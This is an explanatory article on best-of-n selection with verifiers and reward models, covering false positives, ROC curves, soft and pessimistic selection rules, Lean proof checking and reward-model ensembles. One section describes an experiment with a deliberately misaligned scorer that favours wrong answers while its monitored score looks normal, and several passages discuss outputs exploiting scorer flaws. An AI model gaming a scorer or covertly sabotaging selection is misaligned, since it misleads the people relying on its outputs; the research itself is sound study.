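In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 6-billion-parameter generator produced 100 candidates per problem and a verifier of the same size chose among them. This did slightly better than taking a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter generator, which is about 30 times larger. The results also gave an early sign that longer lists of candidates could reduce accuracy.

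Accuracy rose as the list grew to 400 candidates, then started to fall. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* suggests that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighed the benefit of searching further. The researchers used 100 candidates in most experiments, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation. They could also improve accuracy by taking a vote on the final answer among the highest-scoring solutions. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was 3 to 5 with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

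A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. According to the paper, this suggests that the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse clues instead of checking each solution thoroughly. That would also help explain why some wrong solutions got very high scores.

The experiments also showed that the best generator for single answers isn't necessarily the best one for reranking. The generator's single answers kept improving with more passes through the training data, but after the first few passes, the chance that at least one of 100 answers was correct fell sharply. The generator had become overconfident, and its solutions had become less varied. The researchers therefore stopped its training after two passes.

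### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20 per cent of the time, 1,000 answers include 200 right ones, of which 190 pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. So 190 of the 230 accepted answers, or 82.6 per cent, are right.

On a harder problem, where the generator is right only 2 per cent of the time, 19 of the 20 right answers pass, along with 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 27.9 per cent of the accepted answers are now correct because the verifier, though just as accurate as before, has far more wrong answers to reject.

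In general, if the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

Tp / [Tp + F(1 − p)]

Resampling until an answer passes doesn't change this share. Every attempt at the same problem has the same chances, so an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whether it came first or fiftieth. More attempts only make it more likely that some answer passes. Writing s for the chance that a single answer passes, which is the denominator above, Iyengar gives the probability of returning a correct answer within N attempts as

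(Tp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The first factor is a ceiling, and the second approaches 1 as N grows. For the two problems above, the results are:

| Attempts | Coverage, p = 20% | Correct answer returned | Coverage, p = 2% | Correct answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 76.6% | 18.3% | 14.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 82.6% | 86.7% | 27.9% |

On the harder problem, 100 attempts nearly always include a correct answer, yet the system returns a wrong one more than 70 per cent of the time. For 90 per cent of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.2 per cent of wrong answers instead of 5 per cent.

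As with ensembles of translation metrics, a vote among several judges reduces false positives only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes. There, a majority of nine verdicts lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 candidates.

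### Can a weak generator catch up?

The ceiling limits how far a weak generator can compensate by making more attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier, then used much larger sets of hidden tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

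Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, even unlimited attempts would give lower accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. This pattern came mostly from tasks with poor tests. In one such task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

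"False positive rate" can also mean the share of wrong answers that pass, and by this measure stronger models do worse. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. This is presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are closer to being right. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. At those pass rates, if the weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent, and every right program passes, about 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3 per cent of the strong model's.

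A developer who switches to a stronger generator should therefore measure the verifier's errors again. If the verifier gives scores, a new threshold may be enough, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. After he reset the thresholds so that 90 per cent of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 did.

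### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and no answer a value of 0. They did not penalise computation, so only wrong answers could limit the useful number of attempts.

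The best number of attempts was often below 10. With a cost of 4, it was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, and with a high enough cost it was zero. The result varied between models, however, and at low costs the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

Later attempts are riskier because tasks differ in difficulty. The system usually solves easy tasks within a few attempts and then stops, so most of the tasks that reach later attempts are hard, and on those a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong. A simplified model in the paper uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In this model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and 42 per cent hard, and the generator is right 87 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 13 per cent on hard ones. The tests accept every right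 program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following results, as percentages of all tasks except in the last column:

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58% |
| 4 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62% |

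If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, because the third adds more wrong programs than right ones. If a wrong program does more than about five times as much harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

### What the ROC curve determines

Many verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses a threshold that an answer must reach to pass. A stricter threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) shows this trade-off by plotting, for each threshold, the share of right answers that pass, T, against the share of wrong answers that pass, F. It starts at (0, 0), where nothing passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everything does. Scores unrelated to correctness give a diagonal line.

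Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, compare best-of-n with *rejection sampling*, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first to reach the threshold. They prove that, for a given question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the ROC curve and the generator's own accuracy p. For rejection sampling, the accuracy is the formula above, Tp / [Tp + F(1 − p)], with T and F taken from the chosen point on the curve. For best-of-n, it is

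1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The second term is the chance that a wrong answer wins. Each of the n candidates is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a share F of all wrong answers score higher than a given wrong answer, ψ(F) is the chance that another candidate scores lower than it. To win, the wrong answer must outscore all n − 1 other candidates. The integral averages the chance that it does so over all wrong answers, and the factor n is included because any of the candidates could be the winner.

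The slope of the curve shows how much more common a given score is among right answers than among wrong ones. If the slope never increases from left to right, the curve is *concave*, and a higher score is at least as good a sign of a right answer as a lower one. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the curve is concave, adding candidates never makes best-of-n less accurate. Accuracy on GSM8K fell beyond 400 candidates, so the curve was not concave for at least some problems, as in the earlier example of a rare exploit with an unbeatable score.

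With a concave curve, rejection sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of answers. For example, the verifier that accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones can be paired with a generator that is right 20 per cent of the time. Rejection sampling then needs 4.3 answers on average and is correct 82.6 per cent of the time, while best-of-5, choosing at random among equal scores, is correct only 60.6 per cent of the time. Best-of-5 always draws five answers, even if the first one passes, and stops there even if none has passed. However, rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and the number of answers it needs for a question is unpredictable.

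The advantage disappears with enough computation. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, both methods approach the same accuracy:

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

This limit depends only on the curve's slope at the origin, where the threshold is strictest. The improvement from one candidate to two depends instead on the area under the whole curve, which equals the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one (with ties counted as half). Short lists are therefore a poor guide to long ones, as they were in the earlier models of scoring errors. The three invented verifiers in the next table all have an area of 0.95. With a generator that is right 20 per cent of the time, their best-of-n accuracies are:

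| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 34.4% | 86.6% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 34.4% | 76.7% | 82.6% |
| 100% | 10% | 34.4% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Suppose a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100 per cent as the list grows. For any list length, there are other verifiers with almost the same results up to that length, one of which eventually reaches 100 per cent and another zero. If the curve is known to be concave, it cannot fall, but it could still rise to 100 per cent.

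Experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models tested the theory by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few questions. The measured curves closely predicted the accuracy of both best-of-n and rejection sampling. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n results with up to three candidates, but their results diverged with more. Across the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, rejection sampling did better at first, and best-of-n caught up as the number of answers grew.

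The same limit may apply to retraining. Dorner and colleagues show that if reinforcement learning rewards every answer above a threshold equally, the output of the best possible generator approaches that of rejection sampling as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

### Scorers built to favour wrong answers

A scorer could also systematically favour wrong answers while appearing to work well. One researcher explored this in quick, informal experiments on MATH problems. In the first, a small generator wrote solutions, and a classifier trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones chose among them. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen solutions that were correct often rose and then fell.

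The researcher then made the scorer deliberately misaligned. A second classifier, built from a much stronger mathematics model, gave its own estimate of whether each solution was correct. The combined score was

(1 − ε) × weak classifier's score − ε × strong classifier's score

The second term penalises solutions that the strong classifier rates as correct. Suppose a right solution has a weak score of 0.90 and a strong score of 0.95, and a wrong one has 0.89 and 0.10. With ε = 0.02, the right solution gets a combined score of 0.863 and the wrong one 0.870, so the wrong one ranks higher despite its slightly lower weak score.

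In the experiments, a small ε greatly reduced the share of correct choices without noticeably lowering the weak score, so someone monitoring only that score would have missed most of the harm. Selecting from fewer candidates worked better against such a scorer, presumably because a shorter list has fewer near-ties to exploit.

The researcher acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. A developer who already had the weak classifier would have little reason to replace it with an untrusted one. The strong classifier also had not been trained to imitate the weak one, and such training might have changed the result.

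### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker is the closest thing to an oracle in common use. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against basic logical rules. For a fixed statement, a correctly working kernel never accepts an invalid proof, so false positives no longer limit accuracy and more attempts can only help.

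Kernels can have bugs, however. In July 2026, the verification specialist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, was false. Kumar then found that the same method could make Lean accept a plain contradiction. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), the kernel had skipped a check on certain data types, and Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the report. Running several kernels written in different programming languages can protect against this because they are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

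A valid proof may also prove the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The first is faithful. The second is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty. The third is trivially true and has nothing to do with the theorem. Systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean accept all three as valid output. If a generator writes both the statement and the proof, resampling until Lean accepts the result favours the trivial version because it is the easiest to prove.

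Translation can also hide mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) translated the steps of students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that the system corrected a student's small error because it stopped the Lean code from compiling. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this *silent correction*. It can cause a false positive in a verifier, because Lean then checks a step the student did not write.

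People therefore still have to check the statement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark of 68 open problems, a program checks each proof, but 17 problems had no formal statement. The researchers generated the missing statements automatically, and according to Epoch AI, the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed each one to make sure it matched the original problem.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 needed both kinds of check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library checked that the code stated the correct hypothesis and used independent proof checkers to confirm that the proof was valid.

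## Is taking the top-scoring candidate the right rule?

In best-of-n, a longer list of candidates is more likely to contain a good one, but it also makes the system rely more on the scorer. A developer can separate these effects by keeping the scorer and changing the rule for choosing a candidate from the scores. Whether any other rule beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n depends on what the developer wants to maximise.

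### Soft selection

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and returns one of them at random, favouring those with high scores. Candidate i, with score rᵢ, has the probability

exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

Here λ is an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, which is the same as taking a single sample from the generator. As λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. Resampling by discriminator odds is the special case where the score is the negative energy and λ = 1.

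Take the four invented translations A to D, with proxy scores of 0.62, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.74 and true qualities of 70, 88, 55 and 92:

| λ | A | B | C | D | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 76 |
| 2 | 18% | 27% | 32% | 23% | 75 |
| 10 | 4% | 24% | 60% | 12% | 68 |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% | 55 |

Best-of-n returns C, the worst of the four. Soft selection picks C less often, but only by making the choice more random. No value of λ makes D the most likely choice, because D has the third-highest score.

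If λ stays fixed while the list grows, the output approaches a distribution in which each text's probability is its probability under the generator times exp(λr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Of all distributions with the same average score, this *tilted distribution* has the lowest KL divergence from the generator. Sampling from it directly is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text.

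How well soft selection protects against exploits depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose λ = 1 and an exploit scores 20 points above every other candidate. Its weight is then at least 485 million times any other candidate's, so the system returns it almost every time it is on the list. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by replacing each score with its percentile among the generator's outputs. The highest possible score is then 1, and when λ is large, no output's probability rises by much more than a factor of λ, even on a very long list.

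They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which makes the list length random. The system draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that every candidate is at or below percentile x is

x × exp(−μ(1 − x))

The factor x comes from the one guaranteed candidate, and the exponential comes from the others. Differentiating gives the winner's density, (1 + μx) exp(−μ(1 − x)), which is close to a pure exponential in x and therefore close to the tilted distribution. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average percentile.

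Ordinary best-of-n was already close to this minimum. Best-of-4 has an average percentile of 0.80 at a divergence of 0.64 nats, and the minimum for that percentile is 0.62. Best-of-Poisson is attractive in practice because it has a single parameter that varies smoothly. It doesn't protect against exploits, because it still returns the top-scoring candidate from every list. Its true quality is an average of best-of-n results for different list lengths, so it can never beat the best fixed length.

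### Finding where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues also conclude that the true quality of the outputs chosen by best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson will rise to a single peak and then fall if true quality increases with the proxy percentile at the very bottom of the range and decreases at the very top.

The condition at the top guarantees that average quality eventually falls, because the candidate chosen from a long list tends to have a score near the top. The condition at the bottom isn't enough to guarantee that quality rises first. Suppose true quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the scores and then declines steadily to 0. This meets both conditions, but average quality drops from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.37 with two. For an initial rise, average quality must be higher with two candidates than with one. The two conditions also don't guarantee a single peak, as the earlier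 example with a bad band near the top showed.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, works in four steps:

1. Collect a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true-quality scores.
2. Replace the proxy scores with percentiles u.
3. Write the expected true quality as a function of the rule's parameter, which is n, λ or μ.
4. Find the value at which the derivative of this function is zero.

For best-of-n, with true quality r(u) at percentile u, the last step means solving

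∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and rounding n to a whole number. In their toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. It peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The equation reduces to n² = 156, so the best list has 12 or 13 candidates:

| Candidates | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

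With an unlimited list and the best λ, about 13.5, soft selection reaches 0.67. In this example it avoids nearly all the harm of an overlong list, but it doesn't beat taking the top-scoring candidate with a well-chosen n.

HedgeTune needs true-quality scores only for a one-time calibration. These could come from people, or from a judge or reward model that is too expensive to run on every candidate. The labelled sample must cover the top of the score range. If one output in 1,000 is an exploit, a random sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing none, and the calibration would then miss the problem. Labelling high-scoring candidates is therefore more informative, provided the calculation corrects for having sampled them more often.

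The derivative can also be zero at a number of candidates that doesn't maximise the success rate. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in the top 1 per cent are good, and all others are bad. The success rate of best-of-n is 42 per cent with 3 candidates, 18 per cent with 14 and 63 per cent with 100. The derivative is zero at a minor peak near 3 and at a low point near 14. A developer who has the labelled sample can instead calculate the whole curve and choose its highest point.

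In the first of two tests of the rules, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and corrupted the proxy scores so that, among the top-scoring summaries, better ones got lower scores. Even when they corrupted only the top 5 per cent, soft selection with a tuned λ improved true quality by about 10 per cent over best-of-n once the list reached roughly 50 candidates.

The second experiment used real scoring errors. The researchers trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. The small models then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall in gold scores was clearer when the training set was small or when 25 per cent of its labels were wrong. In those cases, soft selection with a suitable λ reached the peak of best-of-n and stayed almost level on longer lists.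 In other runs, gold scores fell from the start, so choosing at random worked best. In a few, they stayed flat or fell over short and medium lists and then rose suddenly.

### A pessimistic rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, look for the rule with the best guarantee when the scorer has a known average error. They define the system's loss as the difference in average true quality between its outputs and those of a hypothetical better chooser, π*, for the same prompt.

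In their sense, *coverage* measures how far the generator is from this better chooser:

C = average of π*(y)/π(y), over outputs y drawn from π*

where π(y) is the generator's probability. If the generator writes a good answer 2 per cent of the time, and π* always returns a good answer in the generator's own proportions, then every good answer becomes 50 times as probable and C = 50. A smaller number means better coverage. (This differs from coverage as the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.)

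The scorer is assumed to have a mean squared error of ε² over the generator's ordinary outputs. A small ε² still allows large errors on rare outputs. If one output in 10,000 is scored too high by 1 and the rest are scored exactly right, ε² is only 0.0001.

Selection can make such errors common. For any rule that chooses outputs with distribution q, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average size of the scorer's error on the chosen outputs to

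√(C_q × ε²)

where C_q is calculated like C, with q in place of π*. Best-of-n raises no output's probability by more than a factor of n, so C_q is at most n and the limit is √(nε²). With ε² = 0.0001, this is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1 for 10,000.

The loss can really grow at this rate. For 100 candidates, suppose the scorer overrates 1 per cent of outputs by 0.1, enough to put them above all the others. This also gives ε² = 0.0001, and best-of-100 returns one of the overrated outputs 63 per cent of the time. For longer lists, a rarer and larger error does the most harm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the total loss by

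C/n + √(nε²)

for true quality between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as good candidates become likelier to appear, and the second grows as the scorer's errors take over. With the best n, the loss is about (Cε²)^(1/3). By contrast, the lower limit that they prove for all rules is a quarter of √(Cε²), meaning that every rule loses at least this much in some cases. If Cε² is 0.0001, the cube root is 0.046 and the square root is 0.01.

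Best-of-n does better if π* raises no single output's probability by a very large factor. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the best possible chooser can raise the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to optimal. On other tasks, the two kinds of coverage, the largest factor and C, can differ greatly. If π* raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000 and leaves the rest almost unchanged, the largest factor is 1,000, but C is only about 2.

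The pessimistic rule has a setting β, which controls how cautious it is, and works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, r − c) over the list equals β.
3. Go through a fresh batch of candidates one at a time. Reject any that score below c, and accept the others with probability (r − c)/(R − c), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted candidate.
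5. If the batch runs out, return one more random sample.

For the four translations, with β = 0.1 and R = 1, the cutoff is 0.683. If the third step uses the same candidates, it never accepts A, and it accepts B with probability 40 per cent, C with 68 per cent and D with 18 per cent.

This rule approximates the distribution q that maximises the average score minus β(C_q − 1)/2. It penalises C_q because selection can magnify the scorer's squared error by that factor. Researchers call this principle pessimism because the rule allows that high scores on rare outputs may be wrong.

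Because the chance of acceptance rises linearly with the score, not exponentially, the rule can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of about (R − c)/β, however long the list. It is also practical to run, since it needs on the order of R/β candidates, while simulating a KL penalty by the same accept-or-reject method can take exp(R/β). If R/β is 10, that means 10 candidates compared with about 22,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

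Huang and colleagues prove that, on a long enough list, the loss is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the lower limit up to a constant. For a fixed β, the bound still holds on every longer list, but a system that starts out better than the bound can get worse as the list grows, until its quality falls to the bound.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with the pessimistic rule at its best β. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the generator's single answers on GSM8K, for the smallest of their four scorers, OASST, and the largest, ArmoRM:

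| Generator | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak scorer, the pessimistic rule turned a loss into a small gain. With the strong scorer it was too cautious, most clearly for Mistral-7B. On one question examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so sampling many candidates did no harm. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because its β was tuned while n for best-of-n was fixed at 8,192. The paper reports that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen, as its theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers. A small trial with open-ended questions was too noisy to show which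 rule was better.

### Win rate instead of average quality

Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* because they use a different measure of success. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) Their measure is the *win rate*, the chance that the chosen output is truly better than a random output from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win. This equals the chosen output's average percentile in true quality.

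The win rate limits how much a single bad answer can lower a system's score. Suppose a system returns a very good answer 99 times in 100 and a bad one once. The bad answer lowers the win rate by about one percentage point, whether it is slightly worse than usual or disastrous. But it can lower average quality by any amount, unless the quality scale is bounded. The earlier proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relied on rare outputs that have a large effect on average quality, and these barely change the win rate.

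Sriraman and Block also replace the squared error with the *pairwise error* δ, the share of random pairs of outputs that the scorer ranks wrongly. They argue that this suits reward models better, because developers train them on comparisons. It also suits best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score, for example, changes the squared error but not δ or the chosen candidate.

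Apart from constants and logarithms, they bound the loss in win rate by

nδ + E(n)

E(n) is the part of the better chooser's probability that a rule can't match if it can raise any output's probability by at most a factor of n. A chooser that returns only the best 2 per cent of outputs raises their probability by a factor of 50, so E(n) is zero for n = 50 and one half for n = 25. They then prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller loss than the best compromise between these two terms, again apart from constants and logarithms. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal for win rate.

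With a badly chosen n it still overoptimises, because nδ grows with the list. Their variant fixes this very simply. It draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up, so with N = 1,000 and M = 50 it picks one of the top 20. If N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-n. On longer lists, M controls how far the system relies on the scorer, and N only has to be large enough to identify the top slice accurately. The loss is then at most a constant times

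E(M) + Mδ + 1/N

which doesn't grow with N.

In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, exploits make up 5 per cent of the top 2 per cent of scores. The variant with M = 50 therefore returns an exploit 5 per cent of the time, whether the list has 1,000 candidates or a million, while best-of-1,000 returns one 63 per cent of the time. On a long list, the variant's average true quality is about 1.49, compared with −1.05 for best-of-1,000 and about 1.37 for best-of-n at its peak.

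Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any factor, there are cases where the pessimistic rule's loss on win rate exceeds their variant's by that factor, even with the best β. One relevant difference is that the pessimistic rule uses the size of the gaps between scores. Stretching the top scores without changing their order alters its choices, but not those of best-of-n or the variant. The paper doesn't show that the cases in the proof are common, and it contains no experiments. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever developers don't need protection against overlong lists.

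### Two different questions

The papers don't contradict each other, because their goals and assumptions differ. Huang and colleagues ask how to get the highest average quality from a scorer whose numbers are roughly right. Sriraman and Block ask how to beat the generator's usual output as often as possible with a scorer whose ordering is mostly right. Neither assumption implies the other. If many outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors can put a large share of pairs in the wrong order, so δ is large while ε² is negligible. Conversely, Sriraman and Block prove that if quality has no upper limit, no rule can guarantee a limit on the loss in average quality, even when δ is tiny.

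When answers are either right or wrong, maximising accuracy also maximises win rate, because a system with accuracy a has a win rate of 1/2 + (a − p)/2 against a generator with accuracy p. Both papers then find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

For open-ended tasks, average quality is a better measure than win rate if a rare disaster does far more harm than an ordinary bad answer, because win rate counts both as losses. However, averaging requires a meaningful numerical scale, which people don't provide when they only compare answers. Win rate may be the more sensible target for a chatbot whose worst answers are merely unhelpful.

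### Which assumptions can a developer check?

The squared error ε² and the coverage C are easiest to measure on tasks where answers are either right or wrong, but tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal on those tasks, so the choice between these rules matters least there. If a verifier outputs the probability that an answer is right, ε² is the average squared difference between that probability and the actual result (1 or 0). If a generator is right 2 per cent of the time on a problem, C = 50 for a chooser that is always right. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so its squared error has no clear meaning until someone fixes a scale for true quality. On open-ended tasks, C is also unknown because the better chooser is hypothetical.

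Pairwise error is much easier to estimate, by having people compare random pairs of outputs, but it must be extremely low to give a useful guarantee. A random choice has a win rate of 50 per cent, so a bound on the loss is uninformative once it reaches 0.5. A scorer that ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly has δ = 0.25, and Mδ reaches 0.5 at M = 2. Keeping Mδ to 0.05 with M = 50 would take a scorer that is right on 99.9 per cent of pairs. Human raters who agree with each other only about 70 per cent of the time couldn't confirm that level of accuracy.

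Real systems can do much better than these worst cases. The scorer in the exploit example ranks only about 75 per cent of pairs correctly, but the top-2-per-cent rule still works well with it because most of its mistakes are harmless noise. The pairwise error rate doesn't distinguish such noise from a tendency to score exploits too highly.

The guarantee also weakens if the rival is a stronger model rather than the generator, as on public leaderboards. For this case, Sriraman and Block assume that the rival is at most L times as likely as the generator to produce any given output, and the error term grows by a factor of L. For long answers from a different model, L could be very large and would be hard for a developer to measure.

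The most useful check, which needs none of these quantities, is for a developer to generate long lists of candidates for a few hundred typical prompts, have people judge candidates from several levels of the score range, and calculate what each rule would have returned. The judgements should concentrate on the highest scores, where the rules differ most. The results are averages over prompts, though, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know the list length at which overoptimisation begins for an individual prompt.

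## Can the scorer be made harder to exploit?

A better selection rule limits the damage from a scorer's mistakes but doesn't correct them. A developer can also change the score itself by training a larger scorer on more data, combining several scorers, lowering the scores of unfamiliar candidates, favouring candidates close to the generator's usual output, or retraining the scorer on the candidates it selected.

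### Combining several scorers

An *ensemble* scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores r₁ to r_k:

- the average, (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ
- the worst score, minᵢ rᵢ
- the average minus λ times the variance of the k scores, which penalises disagreement

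In an invented example with five scorers, candidate 1 is good and the other two are bad:

| Candidate | Five scores | Average | Worst | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 8.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.53 |
| 3 | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

Candidate 2 exploits a flaw in one of the five scorers. It beats candidate 1 when the scores are averaged but loses to it under the other two rules. Candidate 3 exploits a flaw that all five scorers share, so it wins under every rule.

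Shared errors also limit the benefit against ordinary noise. If each scorer's error has variance σ² and any two scorers' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

In the earlier model with unit variances, a single scorer choosing from 100 candidates reaches a true quality of 1.77. Averaging five scorers with independent errors would raise this to 2.29. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, five scorers reach only 1.98, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05.

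Taking the worst score or penalising disagreement also requires scores on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Suppose one scorer gives every candidate for a prompt 10 points less than the others do. Its score is then always the worst, and the other four have no influence. The ranking by average score doesn't change, because every candidate's average falls by the same amount. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero.

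Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 44 million. They trained the five proxies in each ensemble on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. With 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single proxy. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels, the improvement was up to about 75 per cent. The gold score never fell with the worst-score rule or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall with averaging when the labels were noisy. A fifth proxy usually added little.

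Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons instead, and examined how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two of the largest, with 3 billion parameters each, chose from 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26 per cent if they didn't. Choosing among 64 summaries raised the score by 2.2 points, as measured by the reward model that made the choice. When other reward models scored the same choices, the gain was 89 per cent as large if they shared that model's pretraining and 76 per cent as large if they didn't.

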